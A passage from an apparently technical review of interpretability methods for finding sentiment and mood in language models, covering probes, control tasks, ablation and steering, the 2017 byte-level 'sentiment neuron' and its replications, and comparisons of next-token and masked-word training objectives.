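If the errors are mostly shared, the lead is statistically firmer, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 points. If they are unrelated, the interval is roughly 0 to 6. Even so, the pattern of unrelated errors is much better evidence for something beyond vocabulary. Word counts fail on 150 passages in both rows. The probe gets 88% of those right if the errors are unrelated and only 40% if they are shared, which means that it mostly goes wrong wherever the vocabulary is misleading. (Some of the 150 may simply have bad labels,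 so someone should read them.)

A researcher may conclude from the three scores alone that training made the labels easier to read, but can't yet tell whether the model represents gloom apart from gloomy words.

Bollepally and colleagues found a clearer lead for the probe over simpler methods. Their layer-11 probe picked the right emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A word-count classifier that gives extra weight to rarer words reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer had combined them, reached 54.5%. The lead varied with the emotions involved. The layer-11 probe beat word counts by 97.5% to 88.1% at telling "sad" from "hopeful", but it scored 60.3% on "afraid" and "terrified", slightly below the word-count classifier's 61.4%.

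The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A language model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the real task and the random one the probe's selectivity.

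A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early recurrent language model, identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labelling of words.

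Control tasks can also help distinguish representations that give probes similar accuracy. A probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 points for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words with the trained layer.

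For affect, the equivalent control would be to label each word "gloomy" or "cheerful" at random. This control doesn't work for whole passages, because a passage usually occurs only once and memorising its label doesn't help predict the label of another. Shuffled labels should therefore give a score close to guessing, as they did for Bollepally and colleagues (10.6%). A higher score would suggest a mistake, such as duplicate texts in the training and test sets.

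*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best possible model for one is a pure memoriser, which isn't true of any natural language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method that other tests had rated as learning little by itself still scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech. If activations preserve each word's identity, random labels may be fairly easy to recover from them, so the control score doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

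Classifiers trained on enough of a model's units can do well with almost any selection, so when a researcher claims to have found the units or directions that represent a property, the natural comparison is an equal number chosen at random. Fan and colleagues trained part-of-speech classifiers on 100 units of BERT. Accuracy was 95% to 98% with units selected by four established methods, and 92% with units chosen at random.

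A single untrained random direction is a much easier control to beat. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) measures how often a positive film-review sentence scores higher than a negative one (the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing). It reports an AUC of about 0.51 for random directions and more than 0.83 for a valence direction derived from nine emotional stories. When the researchers replaced all the content words in the stories with invented words and derived the direction again, the AUC fell to about 0.52. This rules out sentence structure as the source of the direction, but not the emotion words in the stories.

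Keeman's scenes address that possibility because they imply emotions without naming them. In one, a table is laid for two, the coffee is cold, and there is an urn opposite. Probes separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in six Llama and Gemma models, three of them base models. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting vivid writing, Keeman gave it 24 equally detailed neutral scenes, and it classified none of them as emotional. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene implied was harder, with an AUC 1.1% to 6.6% lower than for texts that contained emotion words.

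Keeman also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on the other. Probes trained on texts that name emotions reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.94 on the scenes that only imply them, while probes trained on the scenes reached 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts that name emotions. The first group had probably learned some vocabulary that the scenes lack. Any change of domain can expose this kind of dependence. For example, a probe trained on film reviews may rely on "boring" and "masterpiece", which are little help with stories. However, Keeman's results rest on a small set of scenes, four for each emotion and topic, and one author wrote them all, so a probe might learn that author's style.

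### Changing the activations

For an intervention, researchers change the activations partway through the network and let the later layers continue from there. Let $\hat v$ be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing the feature (directional ablation) means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h'=h-(\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

If $\hat v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ is (3, 1), the part of $h$ along $\hat v$ has length 2.6, and subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08). For a feature that occupies several dimensions, the formula becomes $h'=h-QQ^{\top}h$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the feature.

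Setting the value along $\hat v$ to 0 can remove more than the information about mood. Activation vectors tend to have a large part in common whatever the text is about. For example, Bollepally and colleagues' average vectors for the ten emotions all had cosine similarities above 0.99. If the value along $\hat v$ is about 9 in cheerful passages and 11 in gloomy ones, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, and that alone might make the predictions worse. Setting it to the average, 10, is safer because it removes the difference between the moods and little else.

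In activation patching, the replacement value comes from another text. Tigges and colleagues made pairs of prompts of equal length with opposite sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". Either all the activations at some point or only the part along one direction can be swapped:

$$h'=h+(\hat v\cdot h_{\text{other}}-\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

If the prediction moves towards the one the other text would have produced, the swapped part affects the prediction. Swapping also keeps the value along $\hat v$ within the range real texts produce.

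Steering adds a chosen amount of the feature:

$$h'=h+\alpha\hat v$$

Khan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activation's length, so that at each setting they moved the activation equally far along every direction they tested, including 50 random ones.

Random controls need more care when dimensions are removed. Removing seven random dimensions may change the activations much less than removing seven along which the activations are large, so a bigger effect could reflect a bigger change. Khan and colleagues therefore matched the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions when they ablated two Qwen models.

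The most direct measure of what next-token prediction teaches is the loss on ordinary text, especially where mood could affect the next word, as in "Through the window, the light was". Many experiments instead ask the model to classify a text and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as answers. But a model could use a feature to answer that question and not to continue a story.

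### Present but unused

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build a large catalogue of the information in language models' activations, according to the history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It was less clear how much of that information the models needed. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues showed that a probe can score highly for a property the model doesn't need for its task (described in *Before the Choice*, 2026). In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time on trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

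A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use, because the property correlates with something the model does need, as gloom correlates with funerals. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) suggests reversing the procedure and predicting the activations from a list of properties. A researcher could then measure how much gloom improves the prediction when topic and vocabulary are already on the list.

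Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe that detects whether a factual statement is true, based on the activations of a Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively. They broke these activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then separately by how much a small change in the feature affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

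Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally large set that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's own output shifted most when its top-ranked features were removed. The contrast was weaker when the test was repeated on five resamples of the data, with 10.5% of answers flipped for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. The figures for affect may differ, but the method would work as well for gloom as for truth.

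A linear probe can fail even when a model's activations encode the mood of a text. For example, two units might each take the value 1 or −1, with gloomy passages at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and cheerful ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. The difference between the two moods' average activations is then zero, and no linear classifier can exceed 75% accuracy. But the product of the two values is always 1 for gloomy passages and −1 for cheerful ones, and a later layer could learn to compute something equivalent.

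The probe may also be in the wrong place or trained on too few examples. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Replacing certain activations in the middle layers changed the models' count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, activations that probes could read well had no effect on the answer.

Ablation can also miss a feature, because a network may be able to reach the same prediction in several ways. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that finding groups of units that work together would require removing every possible combination, which is infeasible. Keeman disabled parts of single layers and counted how many of these removals lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on the scenes without emotion words. In the smallest assistant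 model, 12 of the 16 attention components had this effect when removed, compared with none in the largest, presumably because the rest of the network could compensate.

Steering has a different weakness, which is that it can change a model's output through a unit the model doesn't use to distinguish gloomy text from cheerful text. Suppose the later layers compute the log-odds of "grey" as $a+2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of units A and B. Unit A varies between −1 and 1 with the gloom of the passage, while unit B is 0.1 in every ordinary text. Adding 1 to unit B raises the log-odds by 2, as much as going from the most cheerful passage to the gloomiest. A steering vector with even a modest component along B could therefore look very effective, even though resetting B to its average would change nothing.

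This is one reason to compare the size of the push with the range of values in ordinary text, and to test what happens when the same direction is removed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Braun steered a Llama 2 assistant on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour and personality, using vectors derived from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour worked about equally well even though they pointed in different directions, so they can't all be the direction the model uses.

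Steering was also unreliable from one question to the next, and Braun reviews earlier studies in which it sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. It worked better when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. A researcher can check both conditions on the gloomy and cheerful passages before steering.

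Judges can mistake incoherence in steered text for an emotion. *Compositional Literary Primitives* used a panel of five language models to name the emotion in each output. Steering with a randomly chosen feature made the text incoherent, and the panel labelled it "confusion" six times out of seven.

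## A byte-level model of Amazon reviews and its sentiment unit

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, researchers at the AI company OpenAI, published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They had trained a network only to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews, and one of its units turned out to track sentiment. They had been looking for a good representation of sentiment and chose the training text accordingly. They were less sure that predicting bytes would produce one, since much of what a network learns from that task is spelling.

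### A month of predicting reviews

The training text consisted of 82 million reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, totaling about 38 billion bytes. The average review was therefore about 460 bytes, or roughly 80 words.

The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a single layer of 4,096 units and about as many weights as there were reviews. An LSTM stores its long-term state in a vector of cell values, one per unit, and updates it after every byte:

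$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

Here $c_{t-1}$ holds the old cell values and $\tilde c_t$ the proposed new content. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes again for each byte, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each unit keeps a share of its old value. If that share stays at 0.999, 77% of the value is left after 256 bytes, but at 0.99 only 8% is left. Radford and colleagues suggest that this entry-by-entry arithmetic may make a network more likely to store a concept in one unit than to spread it over many.

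They trained the network for one pass through the reviews, which took about a month on four GPUs. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), gives the speed as 12,500 characters per second. At that speed, 38 billion bytes take 35 days. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, which means the model gave the correct byte a probability of about 0.46 on average (geometric mean). A model that gave equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would have a loss of 8 bits per byte.

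### One unit among 4,096

To classify a text, the researchers set the network's state to zero, ran the text through the network and took the cell values after the last byte. They trained a logistic-regression classifier on those 4,096 values. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on positive and negative sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models.

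The classifier worked best with few labels when it had an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, and it then used surprisingly few units. An invented example shows why this was a clue. Suppose that one unit is 1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, while sixteen others are 0.25 and −0.25. A classifier that needs scores of 4 and −4 could use the first unit alone with a weight of 4, the other sixteen with weights of 1, or half of each:

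| | Squared penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First unit alone | 16 | 4 |
| The other sixteen | 16 | 16 |
| Half of each | 8 | 10 |

The squared penalty favours spreading the weight, whereas the L1 penalty favours putting it all on the first unit. The researchers looked at which units contributed most on various datasets and found one that corresponded directly to sentiment. Its final values on IMDb film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDb test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

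(In the example, though, the other sixteen units contain the same information about sentiment as the first one. The L1 penalty gives them weights of zero anyway. It can reveal a good unit, but it can't show that the rest of the network lacks the information.)

Because the network had already learned to track sentiment, the classifier needed very few labels. OpenAI reports that 11 labelled sentences were enough to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and that 232 were enough to match the 30-model ensemble. The labels are needed for little more than choosing the unit, setting the threshold and determining which end of the scale is positive. Next-byte training doesn't favour either end, and in some later replications the unit's scale was reversed.

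As the network processes text, the unit's value changes sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it falls after "lost" and again at the end, although "in the film" isn't negative in itself. The network apparently keeps updating its estimate of a phrase's sentiment until the phrase is complete. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of the local sentiment, which is a narrower property than mood.

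### Writing reviews with the unit fixed

Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1 for every byte. At 1, one sample began "Best hammock ever!" At −1, one complained that a package was blank and called it "A waste of time and money." The researchers changed nothing else, so the unit evidently can influence which byte comes next, which is stronger evidence than any classification score that the network uses the unit.

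This is still limited evidence. The researchers published only a handful of samples, with no count of how often the sentiment matched what was intended and no comparison with fixing another unit. They also held the unit at an extreme for the whole review, whereas its value rises and falls in ordinary text. Their control over sentiment was imperfect, since one of the negative samples opens with "Great little item". In a revised version of the paper, submitted to a conference under the same title, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), the researchers acknowledge that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences. They suggest that the training text may be responsible, because it had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

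The paper doesn't report how much worse the network predicts real reviews when the unit is held at its average value.

### Repeating the experiment

Two more networks gave similar results, which suggests that the sentiment unit was not a fluke. For the conference version, the researchers trained a second network with the same settings except for how they parameterised the weights. Its best unit, which they chose on validation data, scored 92.42% on IMDb. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained their own copy and again found one unit with a far larger classifier weight than the others.

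Smaller replications had weaker results. Carvalho, in a master's project at the University of Freiburg, trained a plain LSTM with 2,048 units on about 65 million of the reviews. On the Stanford sentences, using all the units gave 84.8% accuracy, and using only the best one gave 80%. Denk (2018), in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis from the same department, varied the amount of training text. No sentiment unit emerged with 200,000 reviews. Results improved with 2 million reviews and again with 20 million. Networks with more units also did better, reaching about 87% accuracy when all units were used.

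The clearest evidence that sentiment comes from learning to predict is in Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, who worked at the chip company NVIDIA. They wanted to cut the training time from a month to a few hours, and in the process they trained the 4,096-unit network many times with different batch sizes and learning rates. Some of these runs went badly, which is useful here, because the networks then differ in how well they predict text and not in size or training data. These are six of the runs, each after one pass through the reviews:

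| Loss (bits per character) | Stanford sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1.476 | 65.4% | 67.3% |
| 1.380 | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.280 | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| 1.218 | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 1.162 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| 1.110 | 89.0% | 92.1% |

Nobody trained these networks on sentiment, but their accuracy at classifying it rises by more than 20 points as their predictions improve. Saunshi and colleagues' theorem, which ties classification to the quality of next-word prediction, would lead us to expect something like this. But small differences in loss mean little. Among the better runs, one with a loss of 1.090 scored 90.6% on the Stanford sentences and another with 1.104 scored 91.2%. With 1,821 test sentences, the margin of error is about 1.3 points either way. A network with 8,192 units reached a loss of 1.038 and 93.8% accuracy. All these scores come from the full set of units, so they don't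 show whether the sentiment unit improved at the same rate.

### Reviews and everything else

Radford and colleagues tested their network on a range of other tasks and called its performance "noticeably lopsided":

| Task | Byte-level network | Best result they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Product-review sentences, positive or negative | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Film-review sentences, positive or negative | 86.9% | 83.1% |
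| Stanford sentences, positive or negative | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Stanford sentences, five grades | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| IMDb reviews, positive or negative | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Sentences, subjective or objective | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Opinion phrases from news, positive or negative | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Pairs of sentences, paraphrase or not | 75.0% | 77.4% |
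| Relatedness of image and video descriptions (correlation) | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The model beat the earlier systems only at telling positive from negative in single sentences from reviews. The product-review sentences came from Amazon and almost certainly overlap with its training text, so that score may overstate its ability. The researchers found the five-grade result confusing. One possible explanation is that a feature whose values cluster around two peaks separates good from bad better than it separates good from very good, although their classifier could also use all the other units.

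The Yelp dataset has 598,000 labelled reviews, so the researchers could test how much a large number of labels helps. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labels and rose by only slightly more than one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. A linear classifier that used the 500,000 most frequent sequences of up to five words was slightly more accurate. The network probably needs few labels for the same reason that more labels help so little. If the network supplies one useful number, a few examples are enough to learn how to use it, and more examples can't add information that the network didn't learn.

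Radford and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the training text. Yelp reviewers care about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which don't come up in reviews of products such as kettles. The relatedness task also includes sentences unlike those in product reviews, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". They had noticed the same problem in earlier work that trained networks on novels and tested them on reviews. They argue that the training text determines which concepts a network learns to represent precisely, and that it is unrealistic to expect a network trained mostly on romance and fantasy to capture the exact sentiment of a review.

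This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from differences between tasks and didn't test it by training the same network on a different corpus. The tasks also differ in other ways. Judging relatedness, for instance, involves comparing two sentences. The opinion phrases from news articles offer the fairest comparison, because the property is close to sentiment and the main change is the kind of text. On those phrases, the network trailed the best system by almost five points. If the explanation is right, a network trained on novels would be a better place to look for mood than one trained on product reviews, since few people write gloomy or tense reviews.

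Denk also tried other corpora, and in one experiment made a rare attempt to find a unit for mood. She trained networks on 57,650 song lyrics and looked for a unit that distinguished songs labelled "happy" from songs labelled "sad". These labels are closer to mood than star ratings are, because a song can be sad without being a judgment of anything. She found no such unit. In preliminary runs with different code, predictions from all the units together were 62% accurate and those from the best single unit 61%, compared with 72.5% for an earlier classifier designed for the task. The test set had only 200 songs, so the margin of error is about 7 points.

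Too little text may explain the result for lyrics, but the amount needed presumably depends on how strongly a concept affects the words. Denk's 57,650 lyrics are well below the 200,000 reviews that failed to produce a sentiment unit, though Denk also trained networks on just 23,220 emails, and in the preliminary runs one unit identified spam 87% of the time, against 91% for all units. Mood in lyrics is probably harder to learn because sad and happy love songs share most of their vocabulary, whereas spam differs from ordinary email in almost every line.

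### What remains without the unit

According to OpenAI, the unit contains "almost all of the sentiment signal". The evidence was that using all 4,096 units scored only 0.58 points higher on IMDb than using this unit alone. But the other units could contain much the same information and still add little to the score, as in the invented example.

Donnelly and Roegiest tested this with the original network's weights. They trained one classifier on all the units, another on all but the sentiment unit, and a third on the sentiment unit alone:

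| | All units | Without the unit | Unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford sentences | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Film-review sentences | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Product-review sentences | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDb reviews | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

The figures differ slightly from the originals because Donnelly and Roegiest divided the data differently. Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on the Stanford sentences accuracy rose slightly. Using only the unit lowered accuracy more, especially on single sentences. On the Stanford set, the unit alone made about 39% more errors than the full classifier. The original claim is therefore best supported on IMDb, where Radford and colleagues made it.

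Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford sentences. They also removed units in order of classifier weight, largest first, and accuracy didn't fall to the sentiment unit's level until only about 100 units were left. These results strongly support their conclusion that a meaningful amount of sentiment information lies outside the unit.

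The comparison with random sets is weaker evidence against the sentiment unit than it seems, because it compares a hundred units with one. If each of a hundred units were right only 56% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be right about 89% of the time, roughly the sentiment unit's score on the Stanford sentences. Real units don't make independent errors, but a trained classifier can weight them much more effectively than a vote does. The sentiment unit is still unusual when compared with other single units. Donnelly and Roegiest found a few that rival it and many that predict sentiment poorly.

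They deleted only a column in the classifier's input. The network still ran with the unit in place, and its other units could take in information from it at each byte. So the experiment shows that an observer can read sentiment from the network without the unit, but it leaves open whether the network needs the unit to track sentiment or to predict reviews. An experiment that disabled the unit inside the network would also need care. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that one unit may take part in several overlapping representations, and disabling it affects all of them.

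Researchers have since made similar changes inside transformers. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a valence direction during processing lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier in three models, while removing random directions of matched size lowered it by at most 0.88 points. That classifier was trained on the unaltered model and not retrained after the removal. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained theirs after each deletion, which allowed it to use the same information from elsewhere in the model. The two results are compatible because a classifier can rely heavily on one feature even when others could replace it. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* found that a measure of emotion in a modern model's activations depended mostly on a few units in each layer. Switching off the two to four top-ranked units in each layer reduced the measure sharply, and switching off as many as 128 reduced it only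 a little further.

The 2017 result is best read as showing that the network learned a lot about sentiment from next-byte training and stored that information redundantly, with an unusually clear copy in one unit. The redundancy doesn't weaken the evidence that prediction teaches a model about sentiment, but it makes "the sentiment unit" a misleading name if it suggests the only place where the network represents sentiment.

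### The last word of a review

The network's advantage was smaller on whole documents than on sentences. Radford and colleagues suspected that it focuses on the last few sentences of a document because it works byte by byte. OpenAI's post suggests that the network has trouble retaining information over hundreds or thousands of steps.

The training procedure may be part of the reason. The network's state carried over from one 256-byte excerpt to the next, but each weight update took account only of how earlier bytes affected errors within the same excerpt. Training therefore put no direct pressure on the network to remember sentiment for longer than about 45 words. (Denk found that the length of the excerpts made little difference, but she measured this on single sentences, where a long memory isn't much use.)

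Donnelly and Roegiest showed how much the end of a text matters by adding words there. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%, so the classifier must have called nearly everything positive. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.2%. One word made little difference to accuracy on the much longer IMDb reviews, but ten positive words lowered it to 50.3% and ten negative words to 53.2%.

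Accuracy barely changed for classifiers that used the average of the cell values over the whole text. They were right on 89.1% of the Stanford sentences with "Wonderful" added and 89.0% with "Terrible" added. On unaltered IMDb reviews, a classifier that used both the average and the final values reached 93.9%, compared with 92.3% for the final values alone. The average therefore adds information about the earlier text that is no longer easy to extract from the final values.

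Such a large swing in the final state is reasonable for a network trained to predict what comes next, because a reviewer who has just written "Wonderful" will probably write something else positive, whatever came before. But a mood should survive a stray word, and these results suggest that a single "wonderful" in the last line of a bleak story could swing the 2017 network's final state. The average is steadier, but an outside observer computes it, and nothing in these experiments indicates that the network keeps such an average for its own predictions.

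### Named emotions, and tokens instead of bytes

Liking a product is only one kind of affect. In *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) trained two networks on the same Amazon reviews and tested them on eight emotions in tweets. One was a multiplicative LSTM based on Puri and colleagues' character-level model, and the other was a transformer that predicted tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

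The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of "angry" labels that are correct with the share of angry tweets that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column is the score for applying the label to every tweet, calculated from how common each emotion is in the dataset:

| Emotion | Share of tweets | LSTM | Transformer | Label every tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 36.2% | 0.763 | 0.832 | 0.53 |
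| Disgust | 38.0% | 0.691 | 0.765 | 0.55 |
| Anger | 37.2% | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.54 |
| Sadness | 29.4% | 0.557 | 0.699 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 18.2% | 0.535 | 0.735 | 0.31 |
| Anticipation | 14.3% | 0.189 | 0.425 | 0.25 |
| Surprise | 5.3% | 0.103 | 0.373 | 0.10 |
| Trust | 5.2% | 0.000 | 0.247 | 0.10 |

The two networks scored almost the same on the Stanford sentences, at 90.4% for the LSTM and 90.9% for the transformer. The transformer did much better on emotions, with an average score of 0.606 against the LSTM's 0.438. For anticipation, surprise and trust, the LSTM did no better than a rule that assigns the emotion to every tweet. A network can evidently be useful for classifying sentiment but help little with some emotions. The emotions the LSTM handled worst are also the rarest in the dataset, so a lack of examples may explain much of its weakness on them.

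These results are weaker evidence about pretraining than the 2017 experiment, because Kant and colleagues fine-tuned their networks, further adjusting all the weights using several thousand labelled tweets. They report that this considerably improved the emotion scores for both designs, so the scores reflect what the networks learned from the labels as well as from the reviews. The labels are also noisy. When raters relabelled the tweets for the study, they agreed 77% of the time on positive, negative or neutral but only 61% of the time on the emotions.

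The transformer's lead also doesn't show that tokens are better than bytes for learning emotion, because the two networks differ in design as well as in the units they predict. Kant and colleagues compared vocabularies using only the transformer. After one pass through the reviews, the version with 32,000 tokens predicted the text better than a version with a small vocabulary, with a lower loss per character, but they didn't make the same comparison for emotion scores.

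Most later models predict tokens, though byte-level models have improved much. *MrT5* (2024) describes several, including the Byte Latent Transformer, which groups bytes into patches of varying length. According to *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), the Byte Latent Transformer performs comparably to token-based models at 8 billion weights. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converts a token-based model with 27 billion weights into one that predicts single bytes without grouping them.

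Someone looking for sentiment in a byte-level model might need to check only a few positions in the text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) studied a byte-level transformer as it copied text and found that it repeatedly drew on the same few positions in the original, as though it had gathered local information there. The 2017 unit's jumps at the ends of phrases may be an earlier example of something similar.

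Newer work on affect has mostly used a different kind of model. *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025) and *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) both use ByT5, a byte-level model from 2022. ByT5, like BERT, learns by restoring missing text, so its results provide little evidence about next-byte prediction.

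## Training objectives compared: next token, masked words, neighbouring sentences and emojis

BERT and the later model RoBERTa both learn by filling in masked words. *SoftMCL* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) reports that, after further training on labelled examples, BERT classifies 90.8% of the Stanford film-review sentences correctly and RoBERTa 92.3%. RoBERTa was trained on far more text and dropped BERT's second task, judging whether one sentence follows another. Since two models with nearly the same objective can differ by 1.5 points, comparing GPT-2 with BERT won't reveal much about objectives.

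A fair comparison has to use the same text, model size, amount of computation and evaluation. Even then, a next-token model makes a prediction at every position, whereas a masked-word model predicts only the hidden words. If researchers hide 40% of them, 100 tokens of text provide only 40 predictions. Any comparison of the two objectives also involves a difference in context, because a masked-word model uses the text on both sides of a gap, while a next-token model can't have access to later words or it could copy the answer.

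### Next token against masked words

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, came close to this standard. They trained transformers with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens of English web text, in the same order. At each size, one model learned to predict the next token and four learned to fill in masked words, with 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the tokens hidden. The masked-word loss is

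$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(w_i \mid \text{the text with } M \text{ hidden})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions. In "She set out two ___, looked at them, and put one back on the shelf", a masked-word model can use the shelf to work out that the missing word is "cups". A next-token model has to predict "cups" from "She set out two" and whatever came before.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on twelve datasets. Only one concerns affect, the Stanford sentences, which are labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. The table compares it with a test of inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The masked-word columns give the lowest and highest of the four scores.

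| Weights | Sentiment, next token | Sentiment, masked words | Inference, next token | Inference, masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 90.0% | 89.8–91.6% | 74.6% | 78.0–79.7% |
| 610 million | 91.1% | 91.4–92.6% | 75.5% | 81.3–83.1% |
| 1 billion | 92.5% | 92.1–93.3% | 71.9% | 82.4–84.4% |

Masked-word training scores clearly higher on inference, by more than ten points at the largest size. On sentiment, the next-token model falls within the range of masked-word scores at two sizes and 0.3 points below it at the third. How many words are hidden matters more than which objective is used. The sentiment test has only 872 sentences, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly two points, so the experiment is too small to show whether either objective is better for sentiment.

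The next-token models learned sentiment sooner than the masked-word models. After 5,000 training steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the 610-million-weight model scored 87.1% with next-token training and 82.1% when trained to predict masked words, with 40% of them hidden. By 20,000 steps the masked-word model was slightly ahead, and at 40,000 steps both scored 90.9%.

Much of the next-token model's early lead probably comes from making more predictions per step. By step 2,000, it had made about as many predictions as the masked-word model had by step 5,000. At those points, the next-token model scored 84.2% and the masked-word model 82.1%, so matching the number of predictions cuts the lead from 5 points to about 2.

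Combining the objectives worked slightly better than using either alone. A model trained for 10,000 steps on next-token prediction and then 32,000 on masked words scored 92.4% on sentiment, compared with 91.4% for 42,000 steps of masked words alone and 91.1% for 42,000 steps of next-token prediction alone. In another experiment, 22,000 more steps of masked-word training raised the next-token model's score from 91.1% to 93.6% and the masked-word model's from 91.4% to 92.2%.

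In fine-tuning, the researchers let every position use the whole sentence, including later words. The next-token models had never done this and had at most 1,000 batches of 32 examples to adapt. Just 2,000 steps of masked-word training raised the next-token model to 92.1%. Some of that gain may come from training the model to use words on both sides, so it isn't clear evidence that masked words teach something about sentiment that next tokens don't.

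Fine-tuning also obscures what the models learned from pretraining alone. Models fine-tuned from step 1,000, near the start of pretraining, already scored about 80%, and the rest of pretraining added only about ten points.

Probes on the frozen models would be more informative. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues didn't report any for sentiment or emotion, but they released the models, so other researchers could run the probes.

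### What the targets require

A near tie on sentiment is less surprising under the hypothesis that a model learns affect to the degree that affect helps predict its targets. Dutta (2026) makes a related claim in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* that standard training objectives for speech and text emphasise reconstructing the language and often under-represent emotional cues.

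In the invented example of "The morning was", knowing the mood saved 0.047 bits. Now suppose the missing word is followed by "and the streetlights were still on", which a masked-word model can also use. "Grey" might then have a probability of 0.90 in gloomy stories and 0.80 in cheerful ones. Knowing the mood would save only 0.014 bits, because the streetlights already make "grey" likely in both.

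Masking can also have the opposite effect. If the streetlights are hidden too, the model has fewer local clues and the general tone becomes more useful. So the theory doesn't predict which of the two objectives should teach a model more about mood.

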